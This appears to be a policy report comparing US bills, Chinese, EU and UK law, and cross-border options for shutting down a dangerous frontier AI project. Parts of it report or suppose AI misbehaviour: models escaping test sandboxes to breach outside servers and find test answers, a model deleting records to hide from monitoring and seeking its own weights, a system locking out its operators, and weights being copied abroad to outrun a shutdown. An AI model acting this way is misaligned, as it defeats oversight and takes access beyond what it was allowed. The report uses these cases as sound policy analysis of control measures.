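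The Kill Switch Act would apply only if the government won several arguments. The model probably meets the $100 million computing threshold, which 100,000 H100s would reach in 14 days if each costs $3 an hour to rent. But the company must also offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify through the models they already sell if that phrase covers all of a developer's models, but an unreleased model never counts if it covers only the model in question. A company that has not yet sold anything is outside the bill on either reading, however powerful its model.

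Deleting the records looks like a covered incident, since the model hid its actions from monitoring. The developer could reply that training tasks are a form of structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define. Even if the secretary found an incident, the actions the bill lists don't include stopping a training run. The phrase "shut down such technology" might be broad enough to cover that. The government could also use the listed power to stop inference (running a model to produce answers). That would halt reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's answers, but it would do much less to stop the earlier stage of text prediction.

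The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development, so the secretary could suspend the training run on the day the evidence arrived. The bill applies to companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so the developer might object, but only weakly, that its model was not yet a frontier model because it had not reached 10^26 operations, which take 100,000 H100s 29 days. If the new model builds on an older one, the older one's computing also counts toward that threshold.

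Proving the size of the danger would be harder. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act treats any loss of control as a critical safety incident, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, but allows emergency action only against a far larger risk. In this case the secretary would have to argue that a model searching for its own weights could foreseeably go on to cause a billion dollars in damage. A preliminary determination might stand on that basis for 45 days. A final order would need better evidence, most of which the developer would hold.

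Both bills depend on someone alerting the government to a problem. The Kill Switch Act gives a developer 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. In that time, the 100,000 chips could complete another half of a 10^26-operation training run.

A real breach in July 2026 exposed the gap in the Kill Switch Act. OpenAI was giving a model a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a closed environment that is meant to have no internet access. The model broke out, took tens of thousands of actions and got into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers, according to Lieu (2026), *AI is already too powerful*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, uses the breach to argue for it. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The drafters probably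 did not have the breach in mind, since the bill's text is dated July 13 and OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. They could close the gap by excluding only what happens inside the test environment. The bill would then cover a model that had reached another company's servers, wherever it started.

### Would a developer pay the fine and carry on?

A developer that defied a Kill Switch Act order for a whole year could be fined up to $7.3 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would have been a little over a third of that. The leading developers have grown much larger since. Anthropic now pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year for computing capacity, which is about twice the maximum fine.

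A year is also too long a period for judging the fine. A developer that expected to pull far ahead of its rivals within a month would weigh that lead against a fine of about $600 million. Homeland Security would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the fine, so the month might be over by then. The department could ask the Attorney General to go to court sooner.

Another weakness of the Kill Switch Act is that a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty monitoring tool, but a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed after an emergency order could claim the same 30 days.

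The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, but the Act poses a greater risk to executives because anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. If the Attorney General shows that a company has violated an order or is about to, the court must issue an injunction, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. A company that ignored the injunction would also be in contempt of court.

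Only the Kill Switch Act provides for audits, operating data or on-site inspection to check that the developer has obeyed. It also requires the developer to preserve the model's weights, which investigators would need but someone could also use to restart the system. Colgan and colleagues complained that policy proposals neglect how anyone would carry out a shutdown. The duty to maintain a kill switch only partly addresses this criticism, because it covers the developer's own controls but not the generators, gas supply or network links that officials would need if those controls failed.

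### The powers that the FRONTIER Act would close off

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's work on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly referred to section 8.

This would rule out using the Defense Production Act, the foreign-threat powers and section 202(c), which would settle many of the legal doubts about them. An official could no longer reserve a developer's chips or cut its electricity because its model was about to cause a catastrophe. If a section 8 order failed, the Attorney General would have to enforce it in court, and the government could not use its other emergency powers, even though it might need several at once. The Kill Switch Act would also be largely unusable for imminent catastrophic risks unless Congress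 added a cross-reference to that Act. A sentence allowing officials to use other powers to carry out a section 8 order would solve both problems and still leave one official responsible for the decision.

Officials could get around the restriction by giving a different reason. A criminal warrant against a system that was breaking into computers would be based on the crime, and an export control could be based on foreign access. The clause binds only the federal government, and the bill's limits on state law concern transparency, audits and incident reports, so a state such as California could apparently still pass its own shutdown law.

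### Where the US proposals stand

The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both bills expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress has not passed them, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

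On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, whereas the original would have blocked new state obligations in the areas it covers. Section 8 could also change before the sponsors publish the new text.

**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.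 One advantage of a standing ban over an emergency order is that officials need not spot the dangerous moment, but they would still have to find violators and stop them.

**Dario Amodei's proposals** fall between the two. In a June 2026 essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found too risky. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was also proposing a power to block risky training, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For a runaway project, that wait could matter more than the blocking power, because it would give evaluators time to find a problem before the model helped build its successor. Amodei opposes a general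 pause, and his plan is an outline for legislation rather than a bill.

### Britain's government rejects a data center power

Members of the UK Parliament have proposed an amendment that would create a power to shut down data centers. Because the power targets the buildings, it could work against a developer that refused to cooperate or a company that only rented out space. The government rejected such a power in September 2026.

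British ministers already have a broader emergency law than any in the United States. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes damage to property and disruption of energy supplies or electronic communications. Ministers can act once the emergency is about to occur. The regulations can prohibit activities and confiscate property, with or without compensation. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either house of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them.

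On paper, Britain's emergency powers would allow ministers to close a data center within hours. Ministers would have to show that the need was urgent and existing law inadequate, and a court could review their decision. Britain did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the officials and data center staff making the first attempt would never have practiced it. A dedicated power would mainly add preparation, because the government could settle in advance who would call whom and what the operator had to do.

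Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, treated large data centers as essential services and let ministers give their operators directions for national security reasons. But the bill was about attacks on computer systems, so it would not clearly cover a data center that was working normally while a customer's AI system attacked someone else. The three largest AI sites in Epoch AI's ranking are in the United States, so a British order would be more likely to stop copies of a finished model from running than to stop the training of a new one.

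### Who could misuse a shutdown power?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The two House bills answer some of these questions.

Each proposed law names a single cabinet secretary, which is good for speed. But the president can dismiss every official the secretary must consult. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security and does not need that person's agreement. The Under Secretary's office might have few experts to spare in an emergency. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, lists the office's other duties, which include licensing independent auditors, reviewing every incident report and collecting fees.

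The FRONTIER Act is fairly precise about what an order shuts off. The order must name the models, describe the restrictions and state what would end them, and it can apply to particular users or uses. For example, a secretary could stop a model from writing attack software while hospitals continued using it to summarize records. The Kill Switch Act requires only a proportionate response. The department must consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but orders have no end date and the bill sets no test for lifting them.

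The power could also attract hackers. CyberScoop published an argument that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers can exploit. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have held spare keys to. The comparison is loose, because the Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the developer and gives the government no key. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off. Still, a control that could stop a widely used model everywhere at once would need strong protection, and a capable AI system might attack it too. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that has locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. To stop such a system, a developer would need a switch that the system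 could not reach, such as a person at a circuit breaker.

The most serious worry is that an administration would use the power against a company it disliked. The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism only months before these bills appeared, according to Judge Lin's ruling. But rejecting the bills would not stop the government from shutting models down. The Commerce Department had already done so with its export-control order of June 2026, which cut off every user because Anthropic could not check their nationalities. Rozenshtein complained at the time that officials had enormous power over frontier AI and no legal standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Section 8 would require officials to state their reasons, tell Congress within three days and prove their case at a hearing.

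However, the safeguards may not protect developers from retaliation. The secretary would choose the hearing officer, and the exception for constitutional claims covers only challenges to section 8 itself or to the secretary's authority. A developer might accept the law but claim officials were using it to punish its speech, which is roughly the claim Anthropic won in California. It might have to wait until the provisional order ended for a court to hear that claim. By then, a false accusation could have kept its best model off the market for six weeks. Congress could let a judge hear a retaliation claim within a few days while the order stayed in force. In a real emergency, the system would stay off, and officials would lose only a little time preparing for court.

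## What powers do China and the European Union hold?

China's government has broader powers over its AI companies than the US government does, and it rarely has to defend those powers in court. The European Union has a law specifically for AI models, but it regulates what companies offer in Europe and gives the EU no authority over the data centers they use.

### China's laws and its grid

Several Chinese laws could support an order to stop an AI project. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Under the Data Security Law, officials can review any data processing that may affect national security, and their decision is final. The National Defense Mobilization Law lets the government requisition civilian property and control energy and telecommunications. But the national legislature's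 standing committee must first declare a mobilization in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security.

The Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024, may be the best suited to a runaway AI project. During a public security incident, the authorities can control buildings, equipment and supplies of electricity, gas and fuel in a particular area. One order could therefore cover both a data center's grid connection and its generators. The law's drafters had riots and terrorism in mind, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to rule against the government for treating an escaped AI system as a public security incident.

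State-owned companies deliver nearly all of China's electricity, so officials would not have to persuade a private utility to risk a lawsuit. In June 2021, Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines, which are warehouses full of specialized computers. This is a rare case of a government disconnecting computing sites because of what they were calculating.

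China also registers AI models. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The assessment deals mostly with forbidden content. The rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer would not have to register an unreleased model that it used to build the next one.

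### Ten days to stop Ant Group's share sale

Chinese officials often tell a company what they want without invoking formal laws. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, was due to begin trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, after a share sale of at least $34 billion, then the largest in the world. On October 24 its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Four agencies summoned Ma and two executives on November 2, and regulators published draft rules on online lending the same day. On November 3 the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing there, citing the meeting and the changed rules, and Ant halted its Hong Kong listing.

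The government stopped the sale ten days after the speech and one day after the summons. Ant apologized to investors and did not sue. It later accepted a restructuring and, in 2023, a fine of about $1 billion.

This is good evidence that Beijing can quickly override one of its richest companies, but weaker evidence about an emergency shutdown, because officials only had to withhold approval for a listing that had not yet happened, and Alipay kept running throughout. Officials could also easily detect the problem because Ma had given the speech in public and Ant had described its business in a prospectus.

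### Telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials began asking companies to justify their purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. The CAC had published no rule, but some companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips told their suppliers to stop work.

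The same pressure continued after President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025. In January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chips could not enter the country. By July, Beijing was preparing to let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 200,000 of them would have roughly a fifth of the computing power at OpenAI's Abilene site.

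*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July and that officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinizing them. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, more than eight months after Trump's announcement. China approved the imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's US license is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that they must stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

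The episode shows that Beijing can control what its largest companies buy without publishing a rule. But those companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, so obeying hindered them less than it seems. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing eased its policy to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips, and still wanted China to become self-sufficient. Both the pressure and its relaxation were meant to help China's AI industry, so neither is evidence of whether the government would hold that industry back.

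### Would Beijing know that a project was dangerous?

A government can have the power to give a company orders without knowing what the company's models can do. In 2021 a Chinese state fund bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A director can ask about a training run, but needs a reason to ask and enough expertise to judge the answer. A developer that expects harsh treatment also has a reason to withhold an alarming test result.

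The campaign against cryptocurrency mining shows how much Beijing can miss. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July 2021 and was back above 20% by September. Some miners had probably kept operating and disguised their locations. A few hundred chips running a finished AI model could be hidden in the same way.

Local officials may help developers conceal their activity. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, supported a cryptocurrency mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity. Party investigators said that he had subordinates falsify statistics to conceal the mining. In 2023, a court sentenced him to life in prison for abuse of power and taking bribes. His sentence might frighten other officials into reporting problems, but they also have strong reasons to protect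 local AI projects. Some provinces have offered to halve the electricity bills of data centers that use Chinese chips, and a national plan from August 2025 calls for AI agents and similar tools to reach 70% adoption by 2027. An official who halted a leading project over an uncertain risk would be working against both policies.

### What the European Commission can do to a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. These are broadly capable models like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026 and cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

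*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it does not comply.

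The European Commission has an unusually strong right to evaluate AI models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its access can include a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and anything else the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. US officials have no comparable general right to examine a frontier model.

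The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the AI Act. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but the regulation sets no such minimum for interim measures. The company can challenge the order in the EU's courts, but the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

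Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. Based on its 2025 revenue, OpenAI could be fined at most about $600 million, roughly one month of fines under the proposed US Kill Switch Act. Using the previous year's revenue also favors fast-growing companies. Losing access to European customers would probably worry OpenAI more than the fine.

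### A model can leave the market and keep running

Taking a model off the European market would not stop a developer from running it in Texas, selling it to customers elsewhere or using it to build the next model. It also might not shut down the computers running the model in Europe. If a dangerous model were running near Dublin and the developer could not or would not shut it down, Irish authorities would have to enter the building or have the power cut. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which also control their police, building permits and most emergency powers.

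Member states can use those national powers quickly. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under a 1952 law to gain the right to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. But within days China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, which threatened European car factories, and the minister suspended the order on November 19. The Dutch law protects supplies of essential goods, so it would be a poor basis for closing a data center. Each member state would have to look for a suitable power in its own laws.

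### The first investigations and the research exemption

The AI Office's first cases concern two similar incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received them.

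According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests. In its requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Four months after its powers began, it had not announced a formal case about two models that had escaped. A lack of staff may be part of the reason. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before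 the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The companies also have a serious legal defense. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape to Hugging Face's servers does not fit that definition well.

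Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act generally covers AI systems that a developer uses only inside the company, unless the company built and uses them solely for scientific research. One reason is that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Another, according to a summary by Apollo Research, which published the memo, is that the Act may apply if a developer's European staff use the output of a system running abroad.

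These arguments are stronger for AI systems (finished products) than for the models inside them. For general-purpose models, the relevant clause refers only to placing them on the EU market. Under the Act's introduction, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used a secret model to build its next commercial one might not qualify for this exemption, but the Commission would have to establish that. If it failed, the EU could examine models already on sale but might have to wait until the most dangerous ones were released.

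### Three governments compared

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power | A different condition in each law, such as a foreign threat or a crime | A broad claim about security, or no formal finding at all | Evidence that a company broke the AI Act, plus an urgent risk for interim measures |
| Speed so far | Three days from the Pentagon's ultimatum to a federal ban on using Anthropic's models | One day from summoning Ant's executives to halting its share sale | No formal case announced in the first four months |
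| Court review | Judges can suspend an order within days or weeks | Companies can challenge some formal orders but rarely do, and informal ones leave little to challenge | The EU's courts can review every decision, but orders normally stay in force meanwhile |
| Reach over sites | Some power through warrants, utilities and emergency laws, with gaps in each | Strong, through emergency law and a state-owned grid | None directly, because the power lies with member states |

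The speeds are not directly comparable because the actions differ. The US government stopped its own agencies from buying a product, the Chinese government blocked a share sale, and the European Commission is building a legal case it expects to defend in court. None of the three has forced an unwilling frontier developer to switch off a model.

China is best able to stop a company it already distrusts, and the EU has the clearest right to inspect a model before deciding what to do. The US government has weaker versions of both powers, but the largest AI sites are on its territory. If a dangerous system were being trained at one of them, Chinese and EU officials could do little except put pressure on the US government or on the developer's business outside the US.

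## What if the computers are spread across several countries?

A government can send officials only into data centers on its own territory. To halt operations at one abroad, it has to work through the developer, the suppliers or another government. The home state is the country where a developer is based, and the host state is the country where a data center stands. The United States is both for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the host state for the computers OpenAI plans to use in Abu Dhabi.

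### Where the chips are and who owns them

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which traces chips through customs records. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but relies more on less powerful ones.

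Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. All five companies are American, so the US government has some authority over their chips abroad as well as at home.

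The companies that use the most compute often own little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, nearly all rented. Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million, but the estimates are uncertain enough that it may have been using more than OpenAI.

Few of the largest sites are outside the United States. China had three of the more than 60 very large AI data centers running or under construction in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Europe's major publicly reported AI sites combined appear to have less computing power than Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*). *The Compute Coalition*'s financial model suggests that developers care most about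 how soon a site can open. By that measure, the United States and the UAE are the most attractive places to build.

### Three projects abroad

The UAE and US governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its first gigawatt would be the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building that first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 MW, about a sixth of the power planned at Abilene, should start running by the end of 2026.

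*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE decided to replace the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a wartime target. Buildings hardened against missiles are also harder to shut down by force, and a government that wanted to stop the project would have to reach more of them.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, in Memphis. China is both Huawei's home state and the data center's host. The United States could make it harder for Huawei to produce more chips, but there is no company or staff at the site that it could give orders to.

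Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. India would control the territory, the power supply and the permits. But Google's engineers in California could stop a computing job there remotely, so Washington would have much more influence there than at Horinger.

### Host, home and exporter

A country may have many AI companies and few AI sites, or the reverse. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compared where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies had a position in nine elements, but only one took place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies had a position in one, while four took place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that the presence of a headquarters or factory is not enough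 to show that a government has control.

| Government | What it can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, as the host state | Enter the buildings, cut the power and close the network links | Stop OpenAI's computing elsewhere |
| United States, as the home state of OpenAI and Oracle | Order the companies to end their jobs, withdraw their engineers and stop providing software | Keep G42 from running the chips for somebody else |
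| United States, as the chip exporter | Refuse more chips and replacements | Switch off the chips already there |

The host country has the most direct power because it can disconnect a site even if the developer refuses to cooperate, although generators and batteries complicate this, as they do in any country. But it may know little about what the computers are doing, because the developer's engineers and records are mostly in the developer's home country.

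The home state can act faster if the developer obeys. An order to OpenAI would bind the company wherever its chips were, and under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 an American cloud provider must hand over data it controls even if stored abroad, which could help investigators find copies of a model. A host country that disagreed could tell local staff to ignore the American order, or it could seize the building itself. It would have a precedent for blocking a foreign order, since a 1996 European Union regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions.

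The exporter's power depends on how much the host wants more chips. In July 2026, BIS eased many controls on exports to the UAE but kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips, except for approved recipients. The UAE government, but not its state-owned companies, can now get these chips without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies on the approved list, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can too (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Every end user of the chips must also be on the list, so BIS can influence who uses a new data center as well as who buys its equipment.

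The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define what this means. If it means moving the legal headquarters, the United States would become the home state of the company that builds the site as well as of those that operate it.

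This deadline gives Washington leverage, and BIS could act sooner. The July rule took effect the day it became public, without a comment period, and BIS could probably remove a company from the list as quickly. If it removed G42, the company would have to stop expanding, but its already installed chips would keep running. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE arrangement to become a template for other partner countries, so more hosts may soon depend on US approval in this way.

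### Agreements that limit the host

A host country can also promise not to use its powers. In 2017, Luxembourg agreed to treat an Estonian government data center on its territory much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter the center without Estonia's permission. Estonia wanted a safe copy of its public records in case of an invasion or cyberattack. The same kind of agreement could protect a frontier AI site.

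A draft law that Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published in April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run data centers in the kingdom under another country's law. If a dangerous system were running in such a center, Saudi officials might have to ask the foreign government to act, or break their agreement with it. They could still cut the power from outside the building, but the legal argument would take time. A host country could avoid this delay by keeping an emergency right to disconnect the site and agreeing in advance whom it must notify.

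Investment treaties are a weaker limit. They commonly require a state to compensate foreign investors whose property it seizes, and let those investors take claims to international arbitration. These cases last for years and usually end in a payment, so the threat of arbitration might make a government hesitate, but it would not get the computers running again.

Satellites have no host state. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must supervise their companies' activities in space. Nobody can disconnect a satellite in person, but the operator can shut it down remotely, and the home state can close the ground stations that communicate with it. This hardly matters yet. The company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, but SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to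 launch up to a million satellites for computing. If orbital data centers ever reach that scale, the home state will have almost all the authority over them.

### A project divided among three states

Suppose a developer has 60% of its compute in one country, 25% in a second and 15% in a third. If only some of these states act, the project keeps a fraction *r* of its compute. If its compute had been doubling every *d* months, it last had that amount

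*d* × log₂(1/*r*)

months ago. The table uses the seven-month doubling time for global capacity given by Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| States that shut down their sites | Compute remaining | When the project last had that much |
|---|---|---|
| Only the state with 15% | 85% | Less than 2 months ago |
| Only the state with 25% | 75% | 3 months ago |
| Only the state with 60% | 40% | 9 months ago |
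| The states with 60% and 15% | 25% | 14 months ago |
| The states with 60% and 25% | 15% | 19 months ago |
| All three | None | Not applicable |

If only the largest host acts, the project loses most of its computers but is still as large as it was about nine months earlier. The setback depends on how fast the project had been growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months, and at that rate the setback would be eight months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* more recently estimates that the capacity sold each quarter now doubles every nine months. A project growing at that rate would be set back a year.

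A partial shutdown might be less effective than it looks from these figures, because the project would keep its current model and software. A project as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025 would have about 700,000 H100-equivalents left, almost twice what OpenAI had a year earlier. That is enough to run about 14,000 copies of a model with two trillion parameters, at roughly 50 H100s per copy.

The developer could also rebuild. If it kept growing at the same rate in the other two countries, it would be back to its original size in nine months. The state with the most compute might be able to prevent this if it also controlled chip exports, as the United States does. An embargo would leave the remaining 40% running but make those computers much harder to replace.

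### Can one training run cross borders?

The share of compute in each country matters more because a developer can train one model across several sites. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network that joins its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 kilometers apart, so that a single job can run across both.

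Training a model across several countries is difficult because the sites must keep combining their results. In the usual method, each site processes part of the data, calculates how the weights should change, and sends those changes to the others before the next step. For a model with two trillion parameters, the changes take up about 4 terabytes, as much as the weights themselves. If a step takes 30 seconds, each site must send about a terabit every second, which is a lot, but a modern undersea cable can carry more than a hundred times as much. Distance is less of a problem, since a signal takes well under a tenth of a second to travel the 13,000 kilometers from Texas to Abu Dhabi through a straight fiber.

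Developers can also reduce the traffic between sites. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their results. In the example above, this would cut the average traffic to about 2 gigabits a second, which many ordinary business connections can handle. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for large models. It showed that the method works, but not how much quality or speed a developer would lose by using it on a frontier model.

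Reinforcement learning is easier to divide across countries. Most of the chips produce attempts at tasks, and they can work separately and send back the attempts as text, as long as they regularly receive the updated weights.

A government that shut down one site would usually interrupt a shared training run, because the other sites would be waiting for its results. The developer could restart from the last saved copy of the model using its remaining sites. If those sites had 40% of its chips, the rest of the run would take about two and a half times as long. Closing the international network links would separate the sites, but each could still train alone.

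### Acting at the same time

All three states must act at almost the same time to stop the project completely. A 4-terabyte set of weights takes little more than five minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit link. If the first state cuts off its site in the morning and the second needs until evening to get a court order, the developer or the system itself has all day to move files and start new copies. Closing the network links before switching off the computers would help if nobody has already sent the weights abroad.

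Police have done something similar against criminals. In January 2021, police from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of Emotet, a network of infected computers that its operators rented out to other criminals. The controlling software ran on several hundred servers around the world. Police took over the servers from the inside and redirected the infected machines to computers under police control. Two EU agencies, Europol and Eurojust, coordinated the work.

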